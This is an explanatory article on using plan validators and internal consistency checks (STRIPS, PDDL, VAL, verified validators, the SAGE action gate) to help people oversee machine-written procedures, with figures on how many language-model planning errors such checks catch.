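# Checking the Internal Consistency of Machine-Written Procedures as an Oversight Signal

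## What is an internal consistency check on a procedure, and why would an overseer want one?

A procedure is an ordered set of steps meant to reach a goal, such as a recipe, a laboratory protocol, a robot plan or a computer program. An internal consistency check goes through the steps in order and tests whether everything each step depends on is in place by the time that step is reached. It can be done without carrying out the procedure or comparing it with a correct version.

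Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write far more procedures than people can try out. About 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice, according to a figure cited in *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine-written instructions. Most of that advice can't be tested automatically, because no program can follow instructions for replacing a kitchen tap and check whether the tap drips. People can read the instructions instead, but this is expensive. Chang and colleagues spent $3,600 to have three annotators check 200 procedures for serious errors.

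In software the backlog is easier to measure, because teams record who reviews each change. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set out to use AI to double each engineer's merged pull requests. The company hit the target in the tenth month. The load on each reviewer also doubled, and within months automated review covered more of the changes than human review did.

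*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 GitHub pull requests written by AI agents had no recorded review. Someone may have read some of these without leaving a record. The figure also depends on which projects the agents work in. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, the agents' requests were reviewed slightly more often than the human-written ones (71% against 65%), but 8% of the reviewed agent requests had only human reviewers, compared with 25% of the reviewed human ones.

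Having another model do the reading has not clearly reduced the backlog. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. This finding is only correlational, and the busiest reviewers may have the most reason to try the tools.

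An overseer is whoever must decide whether to trust, review or reject a model's output, and an oversight signal is any measurement that helps with that decision. Consistency checks are a natural candidate because the errors they look for are common. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) covers four models on planning problems of 2 to 30 actions, and the most frequent failure was an action that could not be taken at its point in the plan.

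### A procedure for making tea

Suppose a model has written these instructions, with the stated goal of a cup of tea with no tea bag left in it:

1. Fill the kettle with water.
2. Boil the water.
3. Put a tea bag in the cup.
4. Pour the water into the cup.
5. Let the tea steep for four minutes.
6. Take the tea bag out.

At any point in the procedure some facts hold and others do not. The facts that hold make up the *state*. A *precondition* is a fact that must hold before someone can carry out a step, and an *effect* is a fact that the step makes true or false. A *domain model* lists the preconditions and effects of every kind of step. For tea it could look like this:

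| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the kettle | none | the kettle holds water; the water is not boiling |
| Boil the water | the kettle holds water | the water is boiling |
| Put a tea bag in the cup | none | a tea bag is in the cup |
| Pour the water | the kettle holds water; the water is boiling | the cup holds hot water; the kettle no longer holds water |
| Steep | a tea bag is in the cup; the cup holds hot water | the cup holds tea |
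| Take the tea bag out | a tea bag is in the cup | no tea bag is in the cup |

If the instructions put pouring before boiling, the kettle holds water when the reader reaches "pour", but the water is not boiling. A precondition fails, so the check flags the step without anyone having to taste the result.

This way of describing actions goes back to STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971. PDDL, the standard formal language for such rules, still uses it.

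### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A procedure is *executable* if every step's preconditions hold when that step is reached. It is a *valid plan* if it is executable and its final state satisfies the stated goal. If the tea instructions ended after step 4, they would still be executable, but they would not be a valid plan because they would not produce tea. A consistency check in the narrow sense tests only executability. Most formal checkers also compare the final state with the goal, which takes almost no extra work.

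A procedure can pass the check and still be unsafe or fail to do what the user wanted. If the steeping time were changed from four minutes to an hour, the tea would be undrinkable, but the procedure would still pass because the table has no entry for time. It would also pass if the user had asked for coffee, because the instructions would be a valid plan for the wrong goal. Adding a rule about steeping times would let the check catch the first error. No rule about kettles and cups would catch the second, because the model made that mistake when it set down the goal, before the first step.

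Safety is more like the steeping time. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot told, "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." One plan puts the knife on the table, and another puts it in a drawer and closes the drawer. Both are executable and reach the goal. Across 23 language models, the researchers found that skill at planning was a poor guide to safety. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a valid plan on 0.4% of the harder tasks but produced a dangerous one on about 28%. The researchers could count the dangerous plans automatically because they had written down, for each task, which actions do harm in which states, such as putting a knife on a table when a child is near it. The planning models never saw those rules. An overseer whose domain model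 also lacks them would pass the plan that puts the knife on the table.

A procedure can also succeed even when some of its steps cannot be executed as written. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied agents, programs in which a language model calls software tools one after another. On 200 tasks from a benchmark of tool use, an agent running on the model GPT-5.4 and following an unchecked plan finished 94% of the tasks successfully, but every call was executable in only 47% of its runs. The agent recovered in 88% of the 106 runs with a bad call, much as a person who finds the kettle cold boils it and carries on. An unmet precondition matters most where nobody can notice it, or where the bad step does damage before anyone can. Rezaeian and colleagues also warn that a fully executable run can still be unsafe or contrary to what the user intended.

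### Inside one procedure, or between several answers

In the strictest sense, an internal inconsistency is a conflict between two parts of the same text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses this sense in its instructions to a judging model, which count incompatible statements as inconsistencies but not a factual error alone. Chang and colleagues give an example from written instructions that call for cutting a board into five equal pieces and later for stacking them with the largest on top.

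Another of their examples is harder to classify. A model's instructions for selling a share of a jointly owned flat leave out the 30 days that the other owners have to make an offer. No two sentences contradict each other, so a checker can detect the gap only if it has the rule that the waiting period is a precondition of the sale. Pouring cold water is the same kind of error, since the words "pour the water" don't mention temperature. A consistency check on a procedure is therefore internal in that it needs no reference answer and no execution, but it still relies on rules about the world, which need a source.

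A related line of work avoids such rules by comparing several answers from one model. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) covers questions that people cannot answer reliably themselves, such as the value of a chess position to a superhuman engine or the odds of a future event. The method uses groups of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second number is lower, at least one forecast is wrong, though nobody can tell which, and both may be wrong even when they are consistent. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original criminal record but approved it after the researchers made the record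 worse.

Consistency of this kind is an imperfect indicator of accuracy. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which borrows survey methods from economics to evaluate language models, states that "Consistency is not accuracy." *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some checks and little signal from others. But adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy chosen checks did not make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

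Unlike a set of forecasts, a procedure has an order, so a reviewer can trace an unmet precondition to the step where it fails. If a tea procedure reaches the pouring step with the water still unboiled, the pouring step may be too early or the boiling step may be missing. The repair may therefore belong elsewhere, but the reviewer knows where to start reading. The check also requires a model of the domain, such as rules about how tea is made, whereas comparing forecasts takes little more than the laws of probability.

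### Three families of check

*Formal* checks are run entirely by a program. For instance, a plan validator simulates a plan against a domain model and reports whether it is valid. It gives the same verdict on every run and names any failed precondition. But someone must first write the rules, and the procedure must be in a form the program can parse.

*Semi-formal* checks have only partial rules, or rely on a language model to apply them. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes one for chains of reasoning. A program recalculates every computation from the values in the preceding state. For each deduction, a language model receives the premises and the rule supposedly used, and judges only whether the claim follows. The chain passes only if every step passes. In a procedure for making tea, a program could track whether the kettle is full, while a model decides whether "piping hot" counts as boiling.

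*Learned* checks use no explicit rules. Instead, a language model prompted or trained for the task reads the text and judges the steps. *BioPRM* (2026) does this for biological protocols. It instructs the judge to work out from the preceding operations what is available to the current step. The judge should not invent an ideal protocol to compare against, or assume that a detail missing from the text was also missing in the lab. People leave obvious things out when they write instructions, so a judge that took every omission literally would object even to a recipe that didn't mention turning on the stove.

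Some judges in this family also use outside information. Chang and colleagues trained one, How2Judge, to find critical failures (errors serious enough to stop a procedure from reaching its goal). Its input includes a reference procedure from the web as well as the procedure being judged.

### Coverage, false alarms and cost

Two numbers describe how well a check works. *Coverage*, which many papers call recall, is the share of erroneous procedures the check flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound procedures it flags. Both are needed, because a check could get perfect coverage by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

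In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, for example, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 block-stacking puzzles and then judge whether those plans were valid. They used a plan validator called VAL to determine which plans were actually valid.

| GPT-4's verdict | Invalid plans | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 1 |
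| Passed | 38 | 54 |
| Total | 45 | 55 |

Coverage was 7 out of 45, or 16%, and the false-alarm rate was 1 out of 55, or 2%. (Valmeekam and colleagues call the 38 bad plans that passed "false positives" because they count a verdict of "valid" as positive. A false alarm here is the opposite error, a valid plan that was rejected.) The coverage figure probably understates how well GPT-4 caught bad plans. The system kept revising a plan until GPT-4 approved it or 15 rounds had passed, and the table counts only final plans, so it omits bad plans that GPT-4 caught and then repaired. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Researchers have since returned to using a model as the sole critic of its own plans, as in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025).

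Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, point out that, by the same counts, GPT-4's judging would keep a robot from executing seven invalid plans, but would take 100 checks and reject one good plan. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens when the robot executes a bad plan. How likely a flagged plan is to contain an error depends partly on how common errors are.

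These checks are usually cheap to run. Chang and colleagues put the cost of judging 7,000 procedures with GPT-5 at about $15, or a fifth of a cent each. But in one experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, on customer-service tasks, checking plans with GPT-5.4 added 40,700 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 177 seconds, with no measurable gain in executability.

Writing the rules takes human time even when a model helps. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) sets out a workflow in which the coding agent Claude Code drafts a contract stating a piece of code's preconditions and the results it guarantees. A person must approve the contract, and the agent cannot change it afterwards without asking. Drafting is now fast, but someone still has to read the draft and know whether it is right.

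Clearing false alarms can cost far more than the judging itself. Suppose half of the 7,000 procedures given to the GPT-5 judge are sound. In Chang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 reported a critical failure in 17.6% of the procedures in which most annotators saw none. At that rate, it would flag about 616 of the 3,500 sound procedures. Based on the annotation budget, one person reading one procedure costs $6, so clearing those 616 would cost about $3,700, compared with $15 for the judging.

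## How does a plan validator check a procedure step by step?

A plan validator keeps a list of the facts that hold. Before each step, it checks whether the step's preconditions are on the list. If they are, it updates the list and moves on to the next step.

The updating rule comes from STRIPS. A state *s* is a set of facts, and each step *a* has three sets of its own:

- pre(*a*), its preconditions
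- add(*a*), the facts the step makes true
- del(*a*), the facts the step makes false

If every fact in pre(*a*) is in *s*, the next state is

*s*′ = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

To apply a step, the validator removes the facts that the step deletes, then inserts the facts that it adds. All other facts stay the same. If a precondition is missing, there is no next state, and *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) leaves the result undefined.

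The order in which the validator crosses out old facts and writes in new ones matters only when a step does both to the same fact. Suppose a robot moves from the kitchen to the kitchen. The validator crosses out "the robot is in the kitchen" and then writes it back in. If it did these in the reverse order, the resulting state would list no location for the robot.

Any fact missing from the state counts as false, a convention known as the closed-world assumption. A precondition or goal can therefore require a fact to be false. For example, the goal of the tea procedure requires that the final state include "tea in cup" but not "bag in cup".

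In PDDL, one file holds the domain model and another holds the particular problem, meaning the objects, the initial state and the goal. The rule for pouring could look like this, with question marks in front of the placeholders:

```
(:action pour
  :parameters (?k - kettle ?c - cup)
  :precondition (and (full ?k) (boiling ?k))
  :effect (and (hot-water-in ?c) (not (full ?k))))
```

Given these two files and a plan, the validator works as follows:

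1. Start from the stated initial state.
2. Find the rule for the next step and put the named objects in place of the placeholders. Reject the plan if there is no such rule or an object is of the wrong type (a cup where the rule needs a kettle).
3. If a precondition does not hold, report the step and stop.
4. Otherwise compute the next state and go back to 2.
5. When no steps remain, test whether the final state satisfies the goal.

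For plain plans like this, one pass is enough, though numbers and durations make the work harder.

### The tea procedure, simulated

Here is the six-step tea procedure from the previous section, starting from an empty state.

| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the kettle | none | kettle full |
| Boil the water | kettle full | kettle full, water boiling |
| Put a tea bag in the cup | none | kettle full, water boiling, bag in cup |
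| Pour the water | kettle full, water boiling | water boiling, bag in cup, hot water in cup |
| Steep | bag in cup, hot water in cup | water boiling, bag in cup, hot water in cup, tea in cup |
| Take the tea bag out | bag in cup | water boiling, hot water in cup, tea in cup |

Each precondition appears in the row above the step that needs it, and the last state contains tea and no bag, so the plan is valid. The last state also contains "water boiling", although the kettle is empty, because no rule deleted that fact. This is harmless here because filling the kettle again would delete it.

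Now leave out the tea bag.

| Step | Result | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the kettle | passes | kettle full |
| Boil the water | passes | kettle full, water boiling |
| Pour the water | passes | water boiling, hot water in cup |
| Steep | fails: no bag in cup | none |
| Take the tea bag out | not reached | none |

The validator flags the steeping instruction, which is correct in itself, because the procedure never says to put the tea bag in. That step could have gone at any of four earlier points, so the omission has no definite location. Taking the bag out would also have failed, but a validator that stops at the first failure never checks that step, so one flag means the procedure has at least one error.

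An unnecessary step can cause the same trouble. If the cook tops up the kettle after boiling it, the rule for filling deletes "water boiling". The next step, putting the bag in the cup, still passes, but pouring fails with the message that the water is not boiling. The validator would give the same message if the boiling step were missing. In a long procedure, dozens of sound steps could separate the mistake from the step the validator flags.

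The validator is also stricter than most readers. If instructions for making tea began with a stray "take the tea bag out", a person would skip that step and still make the tea. Some descriptions of STRIPS similarly let an impossible step pass without any effect, but PDDL validators reject the whole plan as invalid.

### What the verdict guarantees

For plans of this simple kind, a correctly programmed validator is exact, so there is no threshold to tune or error rate to estimate. It passes a plan only if the goal follows from the initial state by the rules, and it flags a step only if the rules forbid that step at that point.

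So if the verdict is wrong about the real procedure, the error is in the validator's inputs. The domain model may have wrong or missing rules, but errors in the other inputs are easier to overlook.

**The initial state.** Some instructions begin with boiling a kettle that is assumed to be full. The validator treats the kettle as empty unless the initial state lists it as full, so it flags sound instructions when that fact is missing. If the initial state wrongly lists the kettle as full, the validator passes instructions that would boil it dry.

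**The goal.** Without the requirement that no bag be left in the cup, a plan that never takes the bag out is valid.

Before a validator can check a written procedure, a person or program must translate its sentences into formal steps. Suppose the text begins "pour hot water over the tea bag", and the translator adds steps for filling and boiling the kettle to account for the hot water. The validator then passes a plan that includes steps missing from the original text. An overseer can find this error only by comparing the plan with the original text, because the plan and the verdict both look fine.

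### VAL

The best-known validator is VAL, which was used to check GPT-4's block-stacking plans in the previous section. It came out of the International Planning Competition, in which research groups enter programs that produce plans. The 2002 competition left the organisers with about 5,000 plans (Fox and Long, 2003, *PDDL2.1*), too many to check by hand.

Drew McDermott released PDDL in 1998 and wrote a simple validator for it, but that program accepted only plans whose steps ran one after another. Fox and Long's new version, PDDL 2.1, added numbers and time. In *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (2003), Howey and Long explain that an automatic validator became possible because the competition had an agreed definition of a valid plan. The validator in turn made the definition usable. Howey, Long and Fox observe in *VAL* (2004) that few people read a formal semantics in detail,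 but anyone can run a doubtful plan through a program and see the result.

By default, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A more detailed setting names the failed step, but this may not help much if the step has many preconditions. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine with complicated starting conditions, where the only problem is that nobody has switched it on. They therefore added repair advice. If a step needs both A and B, VAL lists whichever are false, and the planner must fix everything listed. If it needs A or B and both are false, VAL lists both, and fixing either is enough. VAL can also produce a full report that describes each step, charts when the steps run and graphs changing quantities.

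The same researchers tried this on plans for the Mars lander Beagle 2, using a domain model that began with just over 50 kinds of action and grew to nearly 70. *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) gives an example in which a human planner wants to examine a rock called "peanuts". The plan moves the lander's arm towards the rock, takes close-up photographs, and at 3,550 seconds starts taking pictures through a microscope. VAL rejects the plan because no earlier step focuses the microscope or moves it into position at the rock.

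Only one kind of action could focus the microscope, so VAL proposed adding it, along with another arm movement. The patched plan still had an unmet precondition. By design, VAL left that for the next round so that the human planner could accept, change or reject each repair. This division of labour seems sensible. The program can identify the missing fact, but there may be several ways to supply it, and some may disrupt other parts of the plan.

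### Numbers, durations and overlapping steps

The tea model has only facts that are true or false. PDDL 2.1 also has quantities, so preconditions can compare numbers and effects can add or subtract them. In one of Fox and Long's examples, a car in Paris has 100 units of fuel. Driving to Berlin takes 40 units, Berlin to Rome 30, and Rome to Madrid 50. A plan for the whole journey fails at the last leg, when the car has 30 units left and needs 50. The validator again flags the problem late, since the driver should perhaps have refuelled in Berlin.

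Steps can also last for some time, in which case each condition must hold at the start, at the end or throughout. In Fox and Long's example of heating a pan of water, the pan must be full and on the heat source throughout, but the cook needs to be there only at the start and the end. The validator replaces the heating step with two instantaneous steps, "start heating" and "stop heating". It also inserts a test between every two successive events in that period to check that the pan is still full and on the heat. It can then run the ordinary simulation.

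Once steps have durations, they can overlap, and two of them may affect the same thing. Under Fox and Long's "no moving targets" rule, no step may rely on a fact or quantity at the instant another step changes it. For instance, pouring can't begin at the exact moment the water comes to the boil; there must be a gap, however small. The rule forbids some harmless combinations, but it keeps the test for conflicts simple.

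Overlapping steps can also conflict through a shared quantity. Suppose the water starts at 20 degrees and the stove heats it by 10 degrees a minute. The model's limit is 100 degrees, so an eight-minute heating step is valid. If someone also applies a blowtorch during those eight minutes and adds 30 degrees, the same step becomes invalid, because the stove can add only 50 degrees before the water reaches the limit.

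Quantities that change continuously are harder to check, because a condition can hold at both ends of a period and fail in between. Howey and colleagues use the condition *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at *t* = 1. A validator that looked only at the endpoints would pass the plan. Similarly, a lander's battery could run too low between two scheduled activities and then recover. VAL therefore has to solve equations to check whether the quantity ever crosses the limit, and it can do so only for certain kinds of equation.

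This check is also slightly inexact. A plan might need an action at time √2, which no finite decimal can express. Fox and Long decided that a validator should accept numbers within a small tolerance, since otherwise there might be no way to write down a correct plan. The same tolerance is also the minimum gap between conflicting steps. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) point out in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* that VAL rejects valid plans if the user sets the tolerance too large.

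### Who validates the validator?

People trust validators partly because checking a plan should take a much simpler program than finding one. But a validator that handles time, numbers and overlapping steps is not very simple, and VAL is written in C++ with many optimisations for speed. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports several bugs in VAL.

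The worst bug made VAL accept invalid plans. VAL could confuse the fact "P OA OB" with the fact "P O AOB", which look the same once the spaces are gone, so a step that needed the first would pass if only the second was true. VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan containing an action with no preconditions, such as filling the kettle, and it crashed on 111 of the competition problems in the tests. INVAL, a validator that Patrik Haslum wrote to follow the definition of PDDL more closely, ran forever on domain models whose object types referred to each other in a circle.

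The name confusion occurs only with an unlucky choice of names, so it probably affected few published results. But it did not show up on the competition problems, and Abdulaziz and Lammich take this as a reason to prove a validator correct instead of relying on tests.

They did this in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if a small core can check every inference. They first defined a valid plan mathematically, without considering speed. The definition took about 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL and 163 for INVAL, though the three programs support somewhat different features. They then replaced the abstract mathematics with efficient algorithms and proved at each stage that the meaning had not changed. The final theorem states that the program accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under the definition.

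The verified validator was still surprisingly fast. On one set of 70 competition problems, its slowest run took about two and a half times as long as VAL's slowest and a fortieth as long as INVAL's.

Users still have to take some things on trust. The theorem doesn't cover the parser, which reads the input files, or the part that displays the result. The definition could also be wrong. To guard against this, Abdulaziz and Lammich proved that it agrees with an older account of STRIPS by Vladimir Lifschitz. Where PDDL is ambiguous, a proof can't establish which reading is right. They left out one way of declaring object types because existing validators interpret it differently.

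Abdulaziz and Koller extended the method to steps with durations. Their validator uses exact fractions, so it needs no tolerance for time. They ran it on plans that two planning programs produced for problems from the 2014 competition, and it gave the same verdict as VAL every time. It was slower than VAL but never took more than a second. The agreement is reassuring about VAL's everyday use but is weaker evidence about unusual inputs, since the competition problems had also failed to expose the earlier bugs. The verified validator also doesn't handle quantities such as fuel or battery charge, so an overseer would still depend on unverified code for a plan like Beagle 2's.

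All these programs need a plan to simulate, so they can't check a planner's claim that no plan exists. Such claims can be wrong. Abdulaziz and Kurz, in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, found that a leading planner sometimes wrongly reported that a problem had no solution of a given length. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses how to check these claims when actions have durations.

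A single proof can also cover many plans. Stein and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6-Sol write programs that produce a plan for any problem in a given domain, along with a proof that the plan will always be valid. Lean, another theorem prover, checked the proofs. The method succeeded in 12 of 13 domains. In one domain, a man walks down a one-way path, collecting spanners to tighten the nuts at the far end. His strategy is to pick up every spanner he passes and use a different one on each nut. The people running the check must specify which problems the proof should cover. The proof for this domain assumes that all the usable spanners lie along the path, so the guarantee doesn't apply if one he needs is somewhere else.

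## How many errors in machine-written plans does the check catch when its rules are right?

Even with the right rules, the number of bad plans a validator catches depends on the mix of impossible steps, missed goals and misread requests. Checking preconditions alone catches only impossible steps. Adding a goal test also catches missed goals, but it catches misread requests only if someone other than the model wrote the goal.

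Researchers can measure this mix by giving a model tasks from a formal domain, running VAL or a similar validator on its plans, and recording how each plan fails.

### How older models fail

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, from October 2026, describes an experiment of this kind with 50 tasks. The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, delivering parcels, assigning traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in beds. Ten have no solution, 35 need at most 29 actions, and the other five, all parcel deliveries, need 39 to 63. Four models read the tasks in English and wrote complete plans, which VAL checked against PDDL files that the models never saw.

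Between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, depending on how the model was prompted. These plans made up 89% of all failures. Another 2.5% to 9% of plans could be executed but missed the goal, and 1.3% were too garbled to parse.

The best results came from GPT-4o when it reasoned step by step before planning. It solved 31 of the 40 tasks, and eight of its nine failed plans were not executable. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, solved ten tasks when asked for a plan directly. Eight of its 30 failed plans were executable, so a check that covered only preconditions would have passed them.

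The same models did worse as agents, choosing one action at a time in a simulator that ended the run at the first impossible action. GPT-4o's best score fell to 16 tasks. Impossible actions caused 84% of the agents' failures. The agents could ask for the current state at any point, but did so before only 7% of their actions. Adding a critic, a separate call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, barely reduced the share of runs ended by impossible actions, from 67% to 66%.

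The researchers therefore advise agent designers to have a validator block impossible actions before they run. They leave open whether the agent would then find a better action. On the tasks with no solution, it would probably keep trying, because the models identified a task as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts, and a validator that rejects plans one at a time does not show that no valid plan exists.

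All four models are now old, and the researchers deliberately chose models without special training in long reasoning, so the 89% figure may not apply to current models.

### How the mix changes with stronger models

The revised version of *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) includes newer models, with plans collected between June and September 2026. It reports how many plans were executable and how many were valid on five sets of problems. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of failed plans that contain an impossible step. These are the failures that a check on preconditions alone would catch.

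| Model | Executable plans | Valid plans | Failed plans with an impossible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol | 73% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 41% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 54% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 46% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 23% | 10% | 86% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18% | 7% | 88% |
| Qwen3 14B | 21% | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14% | 5% | 91% |

Coverage for the four small open models at the bottom is about the same as in the October experiment. It is lower for the stronger models, and the true figures are probably even lower.

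Nearly all of GPT 6 Sol's unexecutable plans came from two problem sets, parcel delivery and the harder version of block stacking. On the other three sets, at least 97% of its plans were executable. The block-stacking test may be at fault. When the prompt was in English with one worked example, GPT 6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the problems, and their averages on every other measure matched to two decimal places. With PDDL prompts, they solved between 90% and 100%. Three models from different companies are unlikely to make identical mistakes. The English prompts might, for example, have described different problems from the ones the validator checked.

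The table also leaves out about a third of the 16,000 plans that Armony and colleagues expected, because a model timed out, gave no answer or wrote something their program couldn't read. So the models are not compared on exactly the same problems.

Better planning does not always lower coverage. In the researchers' 2025 tests, 91% of o4-mini's plans on two of the problem sets were executable and 91% were valid, so nearly every plan that failed had an impossible step.

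### Plans that run but miss the goal

Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave nine models 93 problems in PDDL and counted how many steps of each plan could run before one broke a rule. The scores are dated, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 is a useful example of a model whose plans mostly follow the rules but often miss the goal. On problems about pointing satellites and taking images, its plans averaged 23.6 steps, of which 23.1 were executable, but only 45% of the plans reached the goal.

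Many of these plans were probably too short. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, averaged 40 steps on the same problems, as did Claude Sonnet 3.7, which solved 85% of them. But broken plans can be hard to detect from step counts, since a plan that goes wrong at its last step loses only that step.

For the same reason, the share of executable steps is a poor way to compare planners. Across all five of Goebel and Zips's domains, 68% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's steps were executable and it solved 42% of the problems. Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its thinking mode solved 63%, even though only 51% of its steps were executable.

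Armony and colleagues counted whole plans and found the same pattern in a much newer model. On their satellite problems, 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans were executable but only 39% were valid, so a check on preconditions alone would catch about 5% of the failures (3 of every 61).

GPT 6 Sol solved all of the satellite problems when the prompt was in PDDL, but only 10% to 34% when it was in English. It can evidently plan in this domain, so it probably misread the goal or the English prompt stated the goal badly. VAL caught these failures because it took the goal from the PDDL file. If an overseer had instead asked the model to write down the goal and validated the plan against that, many of the failed plans might have passed.

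### SAGE, a gate between the planner and the robot

The validators in these experiments mostly graded plans. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses a validator in a planner for household robots to check each action before the robot tries it.

In SAGE, a language model splits a task into two to five sub-goals and writes steps for each, using similar solved tasks as examples. The gate is a Python program of about 250 lines. It tracks where the robot has arrived, what the robot has found and is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. To pick something up, the robot must have found it and must have an empty hand. To put something into a container, the robot must have opened the container.

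Suppose a plan tells the robot to take a potato from a closed fridge. The gate blocks the action and reports the rule it breaks. The language model then rewrites the remaining steps of the current sub-goal, leaving finished steps and later sub-goals unchanged.

The check takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a computer small enough for a robot to carry, and it makes no calls to a language model. Writing the plan takes the model several seconds. The planner as a whole uses about seven times as many tokens as asking a model for a plan in one go.

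#### What the gate does by itself

Bui and colleagues tested several planners with the gate on and off in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. The gate blocked 206 actions across four language models and 38 tasks. They then measured the share of steps that the simulator accepted. This test is fairly independent because the gate has no access to the simulator's results.

| Planner | Change in share of steps accepted | Statistically significant? |
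|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole plan in one go | +0.107 | yes |
| Reasons step by step first | +0.081 | no |
| Splits the task into sub-goals | +0.041 | no |
| SAGE | +0.016 | no |

The planner with no structure or checks of its own gained 10.7 percentage points. The others may have gained less because they left fewer mistakes for the gate to catch. There were only 38 tasks, so the lack of a significant result for the step-by-step planner is weak evidence that the gate doesn't help it.

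The rule check had a more mixed effect on VirtualHome, a household benchmark with its own scoring. Bui and colleagues ran SAGE on 305 tasks with and without the check and changed nothing else. With the check, executability rose by 3.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, but fell by 1.5 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. The check reduced redundant steps with every model, but it did not make the plans more likely to achieve the right goal.

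Bui and colleagues attribute the largest model's result to saturation, meaning it had few such errors left to fix. Saturation would explain no gain better than it would explain a loss. They wrote the rules for AI2-THOR, so the gate may also have flagged some steps that were fine in VirtualHome, and the model may have made those steps worse by rewriting them.

#### What the whole planner does

Bui and colleagues also report that precondition failures fell from 4.5% with the planner that writes everything in one go to 0.27% with the whole of SAGE, including the sub-goals, the stored examples and the rewriting. The gate surely contributed, but the full reduction can't be attributed to it. The comparison also favours SAGE because its stored examples overlap with the 38 test tasks.

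In the same comparison, the simulator accepted 60% of the simpler planner's steps and 71% of SAGE's. It still refused 29% of SAGE's steps, although hardly any of them broke the gate's rules. Bui and colleagues say the main remaining problem was ambiguous object names. A plan might include a "cup" when the simulator has only a "mug". Correct rules about hands and fridges can still miss this kind of error.

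Two people, one of them an author of the paper, rated 72 results without knowing which planner produced them. They judged that SAGE completed the task 53% of the time, compared with 40% for the planner that writes everything at once and 28% for the one that only adds sub-goals. These ratings again measure the whole planner, and given the VirtualHome result, the gate may not be the reason for the improvement.

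#### Learning the rules from logs

Bui and colleagues wrote SAGE's rules by hand and also had a program infer them from logs of past actions. Each log entry contains the state before an action, the action and whether it succeeded. For each kind of action, the program looks for the combination of facts on which success depends. If picking things up works only when the robot has found the object and has an empty hand, those two facts become the preconditions.

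The program recovered 14 of 16 rules in AI2-THOR's standard rooms and 13 of 16 in computer-generated houses that were new to it. It scored 0.89 on held-out data from ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. The learned rules worked about as well as the handwritten ones. When the researchers deleted rules at random, the gate got worse only gradually.

This method needs logs that include failures as well as successes. Failures are easy to collect in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to make actual mistakes, such as dropping glasses. The program also can't learn a precondition that depends on something missing from the logs. If the logs never record whether a cupboard is locked, the program can only learn that opening cupboards sometimes fails.

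### Sending the errors back to the model

Blocking a bad action prevents harm but doesn't get the task done. Many systems therefore send the validator's report back to the language model in a loop:

1. The model writes a plan.
2. The validator checks it.
3. If the plan fails, a program puts the error into words and adds it to the prompt.
4. The model tries again, until a plan passes or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

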